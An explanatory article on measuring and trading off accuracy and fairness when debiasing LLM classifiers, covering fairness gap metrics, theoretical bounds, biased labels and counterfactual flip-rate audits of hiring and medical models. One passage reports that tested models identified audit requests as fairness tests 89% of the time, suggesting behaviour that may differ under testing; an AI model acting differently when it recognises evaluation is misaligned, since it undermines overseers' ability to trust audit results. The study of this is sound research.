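# The accuracy–fairness trade-off in debiasing LLM classifiers and how to measure it

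## How an LLM classifies, and how gaps between groups are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. An LLM classifier is an LLM used to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example to sort comments into toxic and not toxic, job applications into reject and invite, or biographies into occupations. Its decisions can differ between groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex, race or religion. Developers can try to shrink these differences, which is called debiasing, but the classifier may then make more mistakes overall. This possible exchange is the accuracy–fairness trade-off. To measure it, a developer needs one number for how often the classifier is right and another for how differently it treats the groups, and there is more than one way to calculate each.

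### From next-word prediction to a decision

The simplest LLM classifier needs no training at all. Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, gave Google's model PaLM 2 S an online comment, followed by an instruction to output "Yes" if the comment was toxic and "No" if it was not. Before an LLM produces a word, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The researchers took the probabilities of the two answer tokens and rescaled them to add up to one:

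score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" 54%, the score is 6 / (6 + 54) = 0.10. The remaining 40%, spread over other tokens, is ignored. In practice, the program gets the same result by applying the softmax function to the logarithms of the two probabilities. With more than two classes, the prompt can pose a multiple-choice question, and the developer compares the probabilities of the option letters.

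These raw scores are often inaccurate, because they shift with the wording of the prompt and the model's expectations from training may not fit the task. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) advises recalibrating them first, by fitting a simple statistical model that maps the LLM's scores to the true labels of some examples. Owners of closed commercial models may also hide the probabilities. When Xian and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, too few for a task with 28 classes, so they gave each missing class a very low value. Where an interface returns no probabilities, a developer can ask the same question several times with some randomness switched on and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. Many hiring studies use only the model's one-word answer, which gives a decision but no score and so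 leaves much less to adjust afterwards.

A developer with access to the LLM's internals can also classify texts using its activations, the long lists of numbers (vectors) it computes as it processes a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The developer collects vectors for a set of labelled texts and trains a small model on them, usually a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. This does not change the LLM.

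Fine-tuning changes the LLM too. The developer trains it further on labelled examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) until its answers match the labels more often. This requires access to the weights and more computing power, so earlier work on fine-tuning for fair classification has mostly used small open models such as BERT and GPT-2.

The choice between these routes affects fairness as well as accuracy. In the PaLM 2 S experiments, a logistic regression on the last layer's vectors separated toxic from harmless comments better than the prompt alone, but its errors were less evenly distributed across groups. The prompted classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as harmless comments about Christians, and the vector-based classifier did so 2.24 times as often. The corresponding ratios for comments about Jews were 1.48 and 1.71.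 A ratio can rise while both rates fall, so these figures alone do not show that the vector-based classifier wrongly flagged more harmless comments about Muslims.

The best input for a debiased classifier also depends on the amount of labelled data. Xian and colleagues built debiased classifiers to predict people's incomes, some from four numbers derived from the LLM's answer probabilities and some from its 4,096-number vectors. The four numbers gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness with fewer than 1,000 training examples, but the vectors did better with plenty of data.

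### Thresholds and error rates

A threshold, t, turns a score into a decision. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) predict the positive class if the score exceeds t and the negative class otherwise. The positive class is whatever the classifier is built to detect, even when that label is unfavorable to the person concerned, as with toxicity.

The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive, here the share of toxic comments it flags. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive, here the share of harmless comments it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive. If only 8% of comments are toxic, a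 classifier that never flags anything is 92% accurate.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two classes perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

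But a high AUC within a group can hide bias against that group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, tested an early version of Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on simple artificial sentences. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", the AUC was 0.98, so the classifier separated toxic from harmless almost perfectly. But when the researchers paired harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, the toxic one scored higher only 43% of the time. The classifier had raised the scores of the whole group, so any threshold that worked for the other sentences would have flagged many harmless ones containing the word. For a later version, which Jigsaw had debiased by adding training data, the figure was 91%.

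Decisions still need a threshold, so the most widely used fairness measures compare groups at the threshold in use.

### Three gaps, and one worked example

Suppose a toxicity classifier processes 1,000 comments about group A and 1,000 about group B. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (base rate) | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Toxic comments flagged | 240 | 70 |
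| Harmless comments flagged | 70 | 45 |
| All comments flagged | 310 (31%) | 115 (11.5%) |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 80% | 70/100 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 70/700 = 10% | 45/900 = 5% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 92.5% |

Overall the classifier gets 1,795 of 2,000 comments right, an accuracy of 89.75%. A classifier that flagged nothing would reach 80%.

For the gaps, let Ŷ stand for the predicted class, Y for the true label (1 is positive, 0 negative) and the letter after the bar for the group. The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of positive predictions:

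|P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)| = |31% − 11.5%| = 19.5 points

The measure does not use the true labels, so it does not adjust for comments about group A being toxic three times as often in this example.

The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)| = |80% − 70%| = 10 points

Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 gives the false positive gap, |10% − 5%| = 5 points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of these two gaps, here 10 points. Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds as conditions that a classifier meets when the corresponding gap is zero.

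Which group is worse off depends on which kind of error is counted. A harmless comment about group A is twice as likely to be removed as one about group B, but the classifier misses more of the abuse aimed at group B.

Published figures follow different conventions. For more than two groups, *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, takes the difference between the highest and lowest rates. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* describes an alternative to the equalized odds gap that averages the two differences instead of taking the larger, which would give 7.5 points in the example. Atwood and colleagues report ratios, and the same classifier would have a false positive ratio of 2. They also use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates. They reason that the original definition concerns people who deserve the good outcome, which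 in toxicity detection is not being flagged. Their "equal opportunity" figures are therefore not comparable with true positive gaps.

The choice between demographic parity and the other two measures depends largely on how far one trusts the labels. If past decisions or annotators were biased, the labels carry that bias, and an equalized odds gap of zero shows only that the classifier reproduces them with equal error rates across groups. Fairlearn suggests demographic parity for such cases but warns that it discards information, so a company that picks carefully in one group and carelessly in another can still satisfy it.

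### Where debiasing can act

The classifier in the example is unmitigated, meaning that nobody has debiased it, and it is the baseline for measuring what debiasing improves and worsens. A developer can debias a classifier at five points. They can change the prompt by adding an instruction to be fair or choosing examples that treat the groups alike. They can reweight, remove or add training examples to weaken the association between group and label. They can add a penalty for differences between groups to the training objective, alongside the usual penalty for errors. They can remove or shift the part of the model's internal activation vectors that carries information about the group. They can also change the scores or decisions after the model has produced them, which is called post-processing.

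Users of a closed model can access only the first and last of these in the LLM itself. Some methods also require each person's group as an input at decision time. Methods that don't are called attribute-blind, and they are often the only practical choice because a comment or résumé rarely comes with a reliable group label.

### The test data

A handful of datasets recur throughout this research, and their quirks show up in the results.

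Civil Comments is a dataset of about 1.8 million news-site comments, which the commenting platform of the same name released when it closed in 2017. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that ten annotators rated each comment for toxicity, though more than 100 rated some. The dataset records the share of annotators who found each comment toxic, and researchers usually convert that share into a yes-or-no label by majority, as *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) does. About 450,000 comments also have labels for the identities they mention, which may differ from the identity of the commenter. One comment can belong to several groups. Base rates differ widely between groups. Borkan and colleagues counted 8% of all comments as toxic, but 13.7% of those that mention women and 28.4% of those that mention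 homosexual people.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the *Bias in Bios* dataset from web pages. It holds 397,340 short biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The classifier has to name the occupation without seeing the sentence that states it. The researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns and computed a true positive gap for each occupation. Their classifiers tended to recognise women less reliably in occupations with few women. Deleting first names and gendered words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but the pattern persisted. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74, so the rest of a biography evidently indicates gender too.

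Adult and ACSIncome are tables of census data. Each row describes one person, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. To put the question to an LLM, researchers write the row out as a list of facts. Adult has 48,842 rows from a 1994 survey and has appeared in more than 300 papers on fairness. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that results on Adult depend heavily on the cut-off. In 1994, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000, so a classifier can be right about most of them by always predicting a low income. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women. With a cut-off of around $25,000, debiasing reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near $50,000.

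Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome as a replacement, with 1,664,500 rows from 2018, and kept the same cut-off so that results would be comparable. Always predicting the more common class gives an accuracy of 63.1% on this dataset, while gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong conventional method, reach 79.7%. Debiasing could therefore lower the trees' accuracy by up to 16.6 points before they did no better than always predicting the more common class. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) made the dataset a central part of a comparison of 11,000 trained models.

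COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dataset of the same name comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 investigation that matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it rated 28.0% of the Black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants as low risk. By the definitions above, the false positive gap is 21.4 points and the true positive gap is 19.7 points.

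Researchers who use the COMPAS data with an LLM ask the model to predict from a defendant's record whether the defendant was arrested again. The file contains an error, which Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced to 998 reoffenders whom ProPublica should have left out. The error raises the rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. It cannot affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes accuracy. A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of a new crime. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, relays advice against demonstrating new methods on COMPAS, because results taken out of context can mislead the debate on criminal justice.

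In a paired-résumé test, the researcher writes two applications that are identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans, and compares the answers. Economists devised the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 LLMs and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Their callback gap is a signed demographic parity gap, and because the applications match, differences in qualification cannot explain it. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models showed a statistically significant preference for White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points.

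The pairs also show whether changing a name changes an individual decision. Under counterfactual invariance, it should not. The pairs cannot be used to measure accuracy, because nobody knows which of the fictitious applicants deserved an interview. A study that debiases a model on paired résumés therefore has to measure any loss of accuracy on other data.

The measured gap can also depend on the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they showed a model several identical applications side by side, it ranked them all equal. When they asked what such a request was for, the models' answer was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications varied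 in quality, the ties disappeared, and being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a rank, at least as much as any racial difference they measured in the rankings.

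## Why parity can cost accuracy, and when it need not

In the toxicity example, 30% of comments about group A and 10% of comments about group B are toxic. A classifier that flags the same share of each group's comments must therefore misclassify some of them. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out the fewest errors such a classifier can make. Their proof uses only the labels and the decisions, so it applies to LLMs as well as to simple statistical models.

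### The base-rate bound

The first step compares the number of comments flagged with the number that are toxic. In group A the classifier flags 310 comments and 300 are toxic, a difference of 10. Behind that difference lie 130 errors, because the 70 harmless comments it flags almost cancel out the 60 toxic ones it misses. Errors can cancel in the total, but each one still counts as an error. The share flagged can therefore never differ from the base rate by more than the error rate. With b for a group's base rate, f for the share flagged and e for the error rate:

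|b(A) − f(A)| ≤ e(A) and |b(B) − f(B)| ≤ e(B)

In the example, this gives 1 ≤ 13 points for group A and 1.5 ≤ 7.5 points for group B.

The second step goes from one base rate to the other by way of the two flagged shares. A detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so:

|b(A) − b(B)| ≤ |b(A) − f(A)| + |f(A) − f(B)| + |f(B) − b(B)|

The middle term on the right is the demographic parity gap. The terms on either side of it are no larger than the two error rates, by the first step. Replacing them with the error rates and moving the parity gap to the other side gives the bound:

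e(A) + e(B) ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap

The example's classifier has error rates of 13% and 7.5% in the two groups, which add up to 20.5 points. Its parity gap is 19.5 points, so the lower bound on that sum is only 0.5 points. With a parity gap of zero, the bound rises to 20 points, and because the groups are the same size, accuracy can then be at most 90%.

Parity caps accuracy at 90% here, so a perfect classifier would lose at least ten points and one with 95% accuracy would lose at least five. The classifier in this example is already below the cap, at 89.75%, so the cap does not imply that parity would lower its accuracy.

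A perfect classifier could reach the 90% cap in several ways, which differ in who bears the errors. If its developer made it flag 20% of the comments about each group, it would miss 100 toxic comments about group A and flag 100 harmless ones about group B. If it flagged 10% for each group, all 200 errors would be missed toxic comments about group A. At 30%, all 200 would be harmless comments about group B that it wrongly flagged.

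A crude method can reduce accuracy by far more than the bound. Suppose moderators withdrew 195 of the 310 flags in group A at random, so that 11.5% of each group was flagged. About 151 of the withdrawn flags would have been correct, and accuracy would fall to 84.4%.

The bound applies to the unweighted sum of the two groups' error rates, so overall accuracy can stay high even when a small group has a high error rate. In the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, and about two-thirds of the people are men. If a perfect classifier were adjusted to satisfy parity by predicting a high income for 31% of each sex, it could still be 93.6% accurate overall. But all its errors would be about women, and it would misclassify almost one in five of them.

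Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on Adult. A second network predicted each person's sex from the first one's internal vectors, and training penalized the first network when the prediction was correct. The table shows the results as they increased the penalty's weight. The last column is the base-rate gap of 19.7 points minus the parity gap.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) | Lower bound on that sum (points) |
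|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

Reducing the parity gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but reducing it by another 0.4 points lowered accuracy by a further 3.5. The errors stayed well above the bound throughout, so the bound is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a real method will lose.

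Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds is compatible with perfect accuracy even when base rates differ. A perfect classifier flags every toxic comment and no harmless ones. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so its equalized odds gap is zero. But it flags 30% of comments in group A and 10% in group B, so its demographic parity gap equals the base-rate gap of 20 percentage points.

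An imperfect classifier can still lose accuracy under equalized odds. If it tells toxic from harmless comments better in one group than in the other, the developer may have to give up some of that advantage to make the error rates match. In *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that the most accurate classifier also has the smallest gaps in error rates only under restrictive conditions. For example, when groups and classes are all the same size, either the label must coincide with the protected attribute or the same decision rule must be best for both groups.

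### The most accurate classifier under parity

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the decision rule that loses the least accuracy for a given amount of parity. For a comment x, let p(x) be the probability that it is toxic and q(x) the probability that it is about group A. Let w be the share of all comments that are about group A. If both kinds of error count equally, the best rule is to flag the comment when

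p(x) > 0.5 + λ(q(x) − w)

The trade-off parameter λ sets how much weight fairness gets relative to accuracy. At λ = 0, the classifier follows the ordinary rule and flags any comment that is more likely toxic than not. In the example, w is 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the classifier flags a comment that is certainly about group A only if its probability of being toxic is above 0.6. The threshold drops to 0.4 for a comment that is certainly about group B, and stays at 0.5 if the text doesn't indicate the group at all.

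When the classifier is given the group, q(x) is always 1 or 0, and the rule uses one fixed threshold per group, which a developer can apply after training. An attribute-blind classifier has to estimate q(x) from the rest of the input, so even the best attribute-blind rule relies on predicting the group, as *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) confirms.

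That paper also proves that the correction can have an awkward consequence. In hiring, for example, a candidate may lose a place while a weaker candidate from the same group gains one, because the weaker candidate's application looks more typical of the group.

The rule also shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose a comment has a 55% chance of being toxic. Flagging it has a 55% chance of being correct and leaving it up has a 45% chance, so switching from flagging to leaving it up loses 0.1 correct decisions on average. For a comment with a 95% chance of being toxic, the loss is 0.9. When the group is known, the best rule changes the least certain decisions first, so the first steps towards parity reduce accuracy only a little and later ones reduce it more. Menon and Williamson proved that the loss never starts to level off as the parity requirement tightens.

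Parity sometimes requires no loss of accuracy. If a developer tolerates a gap of five points and the most accurate classifier has a gap of four, that classifier is the best rule, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) sets out. How much parity is possible without losing accuracy depends on how strongly the features that predict the label also predict the group. If the signs of toxicity carry little information about which group a comment mentions, even a strict parity requirement changes few decisions.

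The best rules for all values of λ trace out the Pareto frontier. An operating point is one classifier's accuracy and fairness gap, and it lies on the frontier if no other available point is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Moving along the frontier toward parity never increases accuracy.

### When the labels are biased

All of this assumes the labels are correct. If they are biased against one group, part of the base-rate gap may not be real. A classifier that corrects for the bias then makes better decisions but is less accurate when measured against those labels.

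Blum and Stangl (2019) made this argument precise in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In their model, the best possible rule selects the same share of an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and is wrong equally often in both. Training-data labelers randomly mark some truly positive members of the disadvantaged group as negative.

Suppose that half the applicants in each group are suitable for a job, and that the best rule accepts half of each group and is right two-thirds of the time. A biased manager records 40% of the suitable applicants from the disadvantaged group as unsuitable. That group's recorded base rate falls from 50% to 30%. Among the members the best rule would accept, the share recorded as suitable falls from 67% to 40%, so a learner that maximizes accuracy on these records will reject the whole group. The records also show a 20-point gap in base rates, so under Zhao and Gordon's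 bound parity appears to reduce accuracy, though the true gap is zero.

An equal opportunity constraint can undo the damage. Because the manager's errors fall at random among suitable applicants, the best rule still accepts two-thirds of the applicants recorded as suitable in each group, so it meets the constraint even on the biased records. Rejecting the whole disadvantaged group would give that group a true positive rate of zero. To meet the constraint, the learner would then have to reject everyone in the advantaged group too, which would greatly reduce accuracy because the labels there are correct.

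Blum and Stangl proved that the constrained learner recovers the best rule if it has enough data, the labels are not too noisy and the advantaged group is large enough. Demographic parity and equalized odds recover it in a narrower range of cases. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and classifiers, if the most accurate classifier is itself fair and the bias stays within certain limits.

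Blum and Stangl's result depends heavily on the assumption that true base rates are equal across groups, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings. Where the true base rates differ, the bound applies to the true labels too.

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that for any biased dataset one can construct ideal data on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the original data. This result has a similar limit, because it establishes only that such ideal data exist mathematically. A developer can tell whether they resemble the real population only with evidence about how the labels went wrong.

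Simulations support the argument about biased labels. In 2019 Wick and colleagues added increasing amounts of bias to simulated data and found that fairness and accuracy could rise together when they measured both on the original, unbiased data. But *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiment, reports that all but one of the fairness methods failed when the bias was in which people were included in the data (selection bias) rather than in their labels.

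### A test with two sets of labels

Testing the argument on real people requires data with both a biased and a better label for each person. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) provides such data, built from records of secondary-school students. The better label is whether the student passed an exam. For the biased label, volunteers guessed the students' grades from profiles that listed eight characteristics, such as study time and alcohol consumption, and a typically male or female name. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school.

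*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) reports that 84.3% of 428 girls and 80.8% of 428 boys passed the exam, a gap of 3.5 points. In the volunteers' guesses, the gap was about 15 or 18 points, depending on how one converts the guesses into pass or fail.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used these 856 records to test ten debiasing methods in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing methods designed for different settings. They trained small neural networks on the volunteers' guesses, applying each method at several strengths. They repeated every run with five random splits of the data and scored the same predictions against both the guesses and the exam results.

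Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when measured against the exam results. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses also did worse on the exam results, so a developer who had only the biased guesses would have picked the wrong method.

Debiasing does not always bring this gain. In an earlier test on the same data, Lenders trained models on the guesses and scored them against the exam results. One debiasing method, massaging, changes the labels of borderline training examples until both groups have the same share of positives. Another, exponentiated gradient reduction, which is also one of ABCFair's ten methods, repeatedly reweights the examples until the model satisfies parity. Both narrowed the gap between boys and girls, but they were less accurate on the exam results than a model with no debiasing,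 because the additional boys they predicted would pass had often failed the exam.

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, started with student records in which the groups had nearly equal pass rates. They treated these records as fair and added bias of a known type and strength. They then trained models on the biased version, applied eight debiasing methods and tested the results on the original records. Several methods improved both accuracy and fairness.

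In one test with biased labels, the two methods that did best on the original labels appeared to do poorly when scored against the biased ones. Biased labels distorted measured accuracy and the equalized odds gap but not the demographic parity gap, which is calculated without labels. Selection bias distorted all three. When weaker members of the disadvantaged group were missing from the training data, massaging created large new gaps. A method that helps against one kind of bias can therefore do harm if a developer misdiagnoses which kind is present.

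The findings from these experiments may not generalize. Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small, and that some bias probably persists in the exam results. Lenders points out that some students may have had private lessons that others could not afford, so exam results can accurately reflect unequal preparation. None of the experiments involved an LLM or free text.

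The choice of data also favours the optimistic result. In the exam results, the base-rate gap between girls and boys is only 3.5 points, so the bound on the two error rates under exact parity is also 3.5 points. Legast and colleagues chose their data because the groups were nearly equal. These studies show that parity need not reduce accuracy when the true base rates are close and the training labels exaggerate the difference, but they don't show what happens when the true rates are far apart.

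Toxicity labels may combine both situations. In Civil Comments, the base rate of toxicity is 14.7 percentage points higher for comments that mention homosexual people than for those that mention women. If the labels are right, exact parity means that the error rates on the two sets of comments must add up to at least 14.7 points. If annotators reacted partly to the identity itself, the true gap in base rates is smaller. To find out, a developer would need more careful annotators to relabel a sample.

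### Gains on both measures from better tuning

Even when the labels are sound, accuracy and fairness can also improve together if the original model was poor. Suppose better training stops the example's classifier from flagging 40 of the 70 harmless comments about group A it used to flag, and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises from 89.75% to 91.75%, and the demographic parity gap falls from 19.5 to 15.5 points. This is consistent with Menon and Williamson's result, because the original classifier was not on the Pareto frontier and so could improve on both measures.

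Defrance and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Islam and colleagues, who found that sensible tuning of a model's settings could improve fairness with no loss of performance. Legast and colleagues cite similar work from 2025, in which tuning reduced the trade-off. If a developer debiases a badly tuned model and both accuracy and fairness improve, some of the gain may come from the extra tuning involved in debiasing. To separate the effect of debiasing from that of tuning, the developer has to tune the classifier without debiasing just as carefully.

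## Counterfactual invariance: how it is measured and what it costs

A classifier is counterfactually invariant if its prediction stays the same whenever an input is edited to change only the group it mentions or signals, for example from "Some people are gay" to "Some people are straight". The original and edited inputs are called a counterfactual pair. Demographic parity and equalized odds instead compare predictions across different inputs, such as all the comments about group A and all the comments about group B. Making a classifier invariant can reduce its accuracy, because it can no longer use whatever information the group signal carries about the label.

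### The score gap and the flip rate

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave those two sentences to a toxicity classifier. It gave the sentence about gay people a score of 0.98 and the one about straight people 0.02. To summarize such differences, they defined the counterfactual token fairness gap. They take a comment x with score f(x), swap its identity term for each of the other terms on a list to get edited copies x′, and average the differences in score:

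gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all copies x′

The gap for a dataset is the average of gap(x) over all comments that contain a listed term.

The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs on which the predicted class changes. It requires only the predicted classes, so a researcher can calculate it even for a model that returns a one-word answer. But it misses score changes that don't cross the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop in score from 0.90 to 0.60 doesn't count, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

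Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found a bias that barely shows in the flip rate. They took biographies of professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, swapped the gendered words and asked the open model Qwen3-32B which of the two occupations each person had. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%. But the model was nearly certain about most biographies, so the swap flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than harmless rewording did.

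### Which way the flips go

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In 30 pairs it invites only the applicant with the White-sounding name, and in 10 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The flip rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The net effect is (30 − 10) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. If the 40 flips had split evenly, the flip rate would still be 4% but the net effect would be zero.

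On matched pairs, the net effect equals the parity gap, so names can affect the results of individual applicants even when the gap is zero.

The June 2026 résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, which used 24,024 pairs per model, shows how far the two measures can diverge. A positive net effect means the model favours White-sounding names.

| Model | Only the White-sounding name invited | Only the Black-sounding name invited | Flip rate | Net effect (points) |
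|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

Which model looks fairest depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average preference, yet changing the name changed its decision more often than it changed GPT-3.5-turbo's. Gemma-4-31B-it has a larger average preference than GPT-5.4-mini, but changing the name changed its decision less than a third as often.

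Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a net effect could be due to chance. The test excludes pairs with the same answer and checks whether the flips split more unevenly than tosses of a fair coin would. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini. The test covers only the direction of the flips, so it can't show whether a flip rate of 7.4% is high.

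Within one model, flips can also be balanced for one attribute and favour one group for another. Claude 3 Haiku flipped on 9.5% of the race pairs and 10.5% of the pairs that contrasted a man's name with a woman's. The race flips were nearly balanced, at 1,099 to 1,183, while the gender flips favoured women by 3,926 to 1,137, a net effect of 5.8 percentage points.

### Flips that any rewording would cause

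LLMs sometimes change their answers after edits that have nothing to do with demographic groups. Yang and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% could be mistaken for high sensitivity to gender.

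The flip rate under harmless rewording therefore serves as a noise floor, and only flips above that rate can be attributed to the group swap. The rewording must be about as extensive as the swap. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer about whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a text's tokens, and in 14% when they paraphrased 60%.

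Running the same prompt twice gives a lower baseline for how much the output changes. Even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, an LLM's answers can vary between runs, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, tests how often this happens. But this check can be too lenient. Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and in 14 the edit changed the output more than repeated runs did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was no longer distinguishable when compared with that of a paraphrase of similar length.

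Those combinations came from MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark that had reported that gender and writing style influenced LLMs' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of them involved gender. All five involved the smaller of two models and the same style edit, which added exclamations and words such as "really".

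To check that a test this strict could detect an effect at all, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far above the noise floor. The test could still have missed subtler effects, since MedPerturb has only 100 patient descriptions. A paraphrase written by an LLM may also alter the meaning slightly, which raises the noise floor. The results show that the effect of gender was indistinguishable from that of rewording, but they don't rule out an effect.

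Equal total flip rates also don't rule out bias. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, rewording flips 20 in each direction, while swapping names flips 30 one way and 10 the other. Both flip 4% of pairs, but only swapping names has a net effect. A careful audit compares both the number and the direction of flips with those of the rewording control.

The résumé audit has no such control, so part of GPT-5.4-mini's 7.4% may reflect sensitivity to any change of name. Testing pairs with two different White-sounding names would show how much. This sensitivity is less likely to explain GPT-3.5-turbo's net effect of 2.12 points, because flips unrelated to race should roughly cancel out over 24,024 pairs.

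### How researchers make pairs

The easiest way to generate counterfactuals is to swap identity terms from a list. Garg and colleagues used 50 terms, 47 of them single words. Swapping one word fails when other words depend on it. For example, if "Christians" becomes "Jews" in "Christians go to church", "church" must also become "synagogue" for the sentence to sound natural. Swapping words that have several meanings can also produce nonsense.

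In applications and medical records, researchers usually swap names, gendered words or both. Gao and colleagues took the names they used from lists that economists had compiled for experiments on human employers. *EQUITRIAGE* swaps the patient's first name along with the gender word so that they match.

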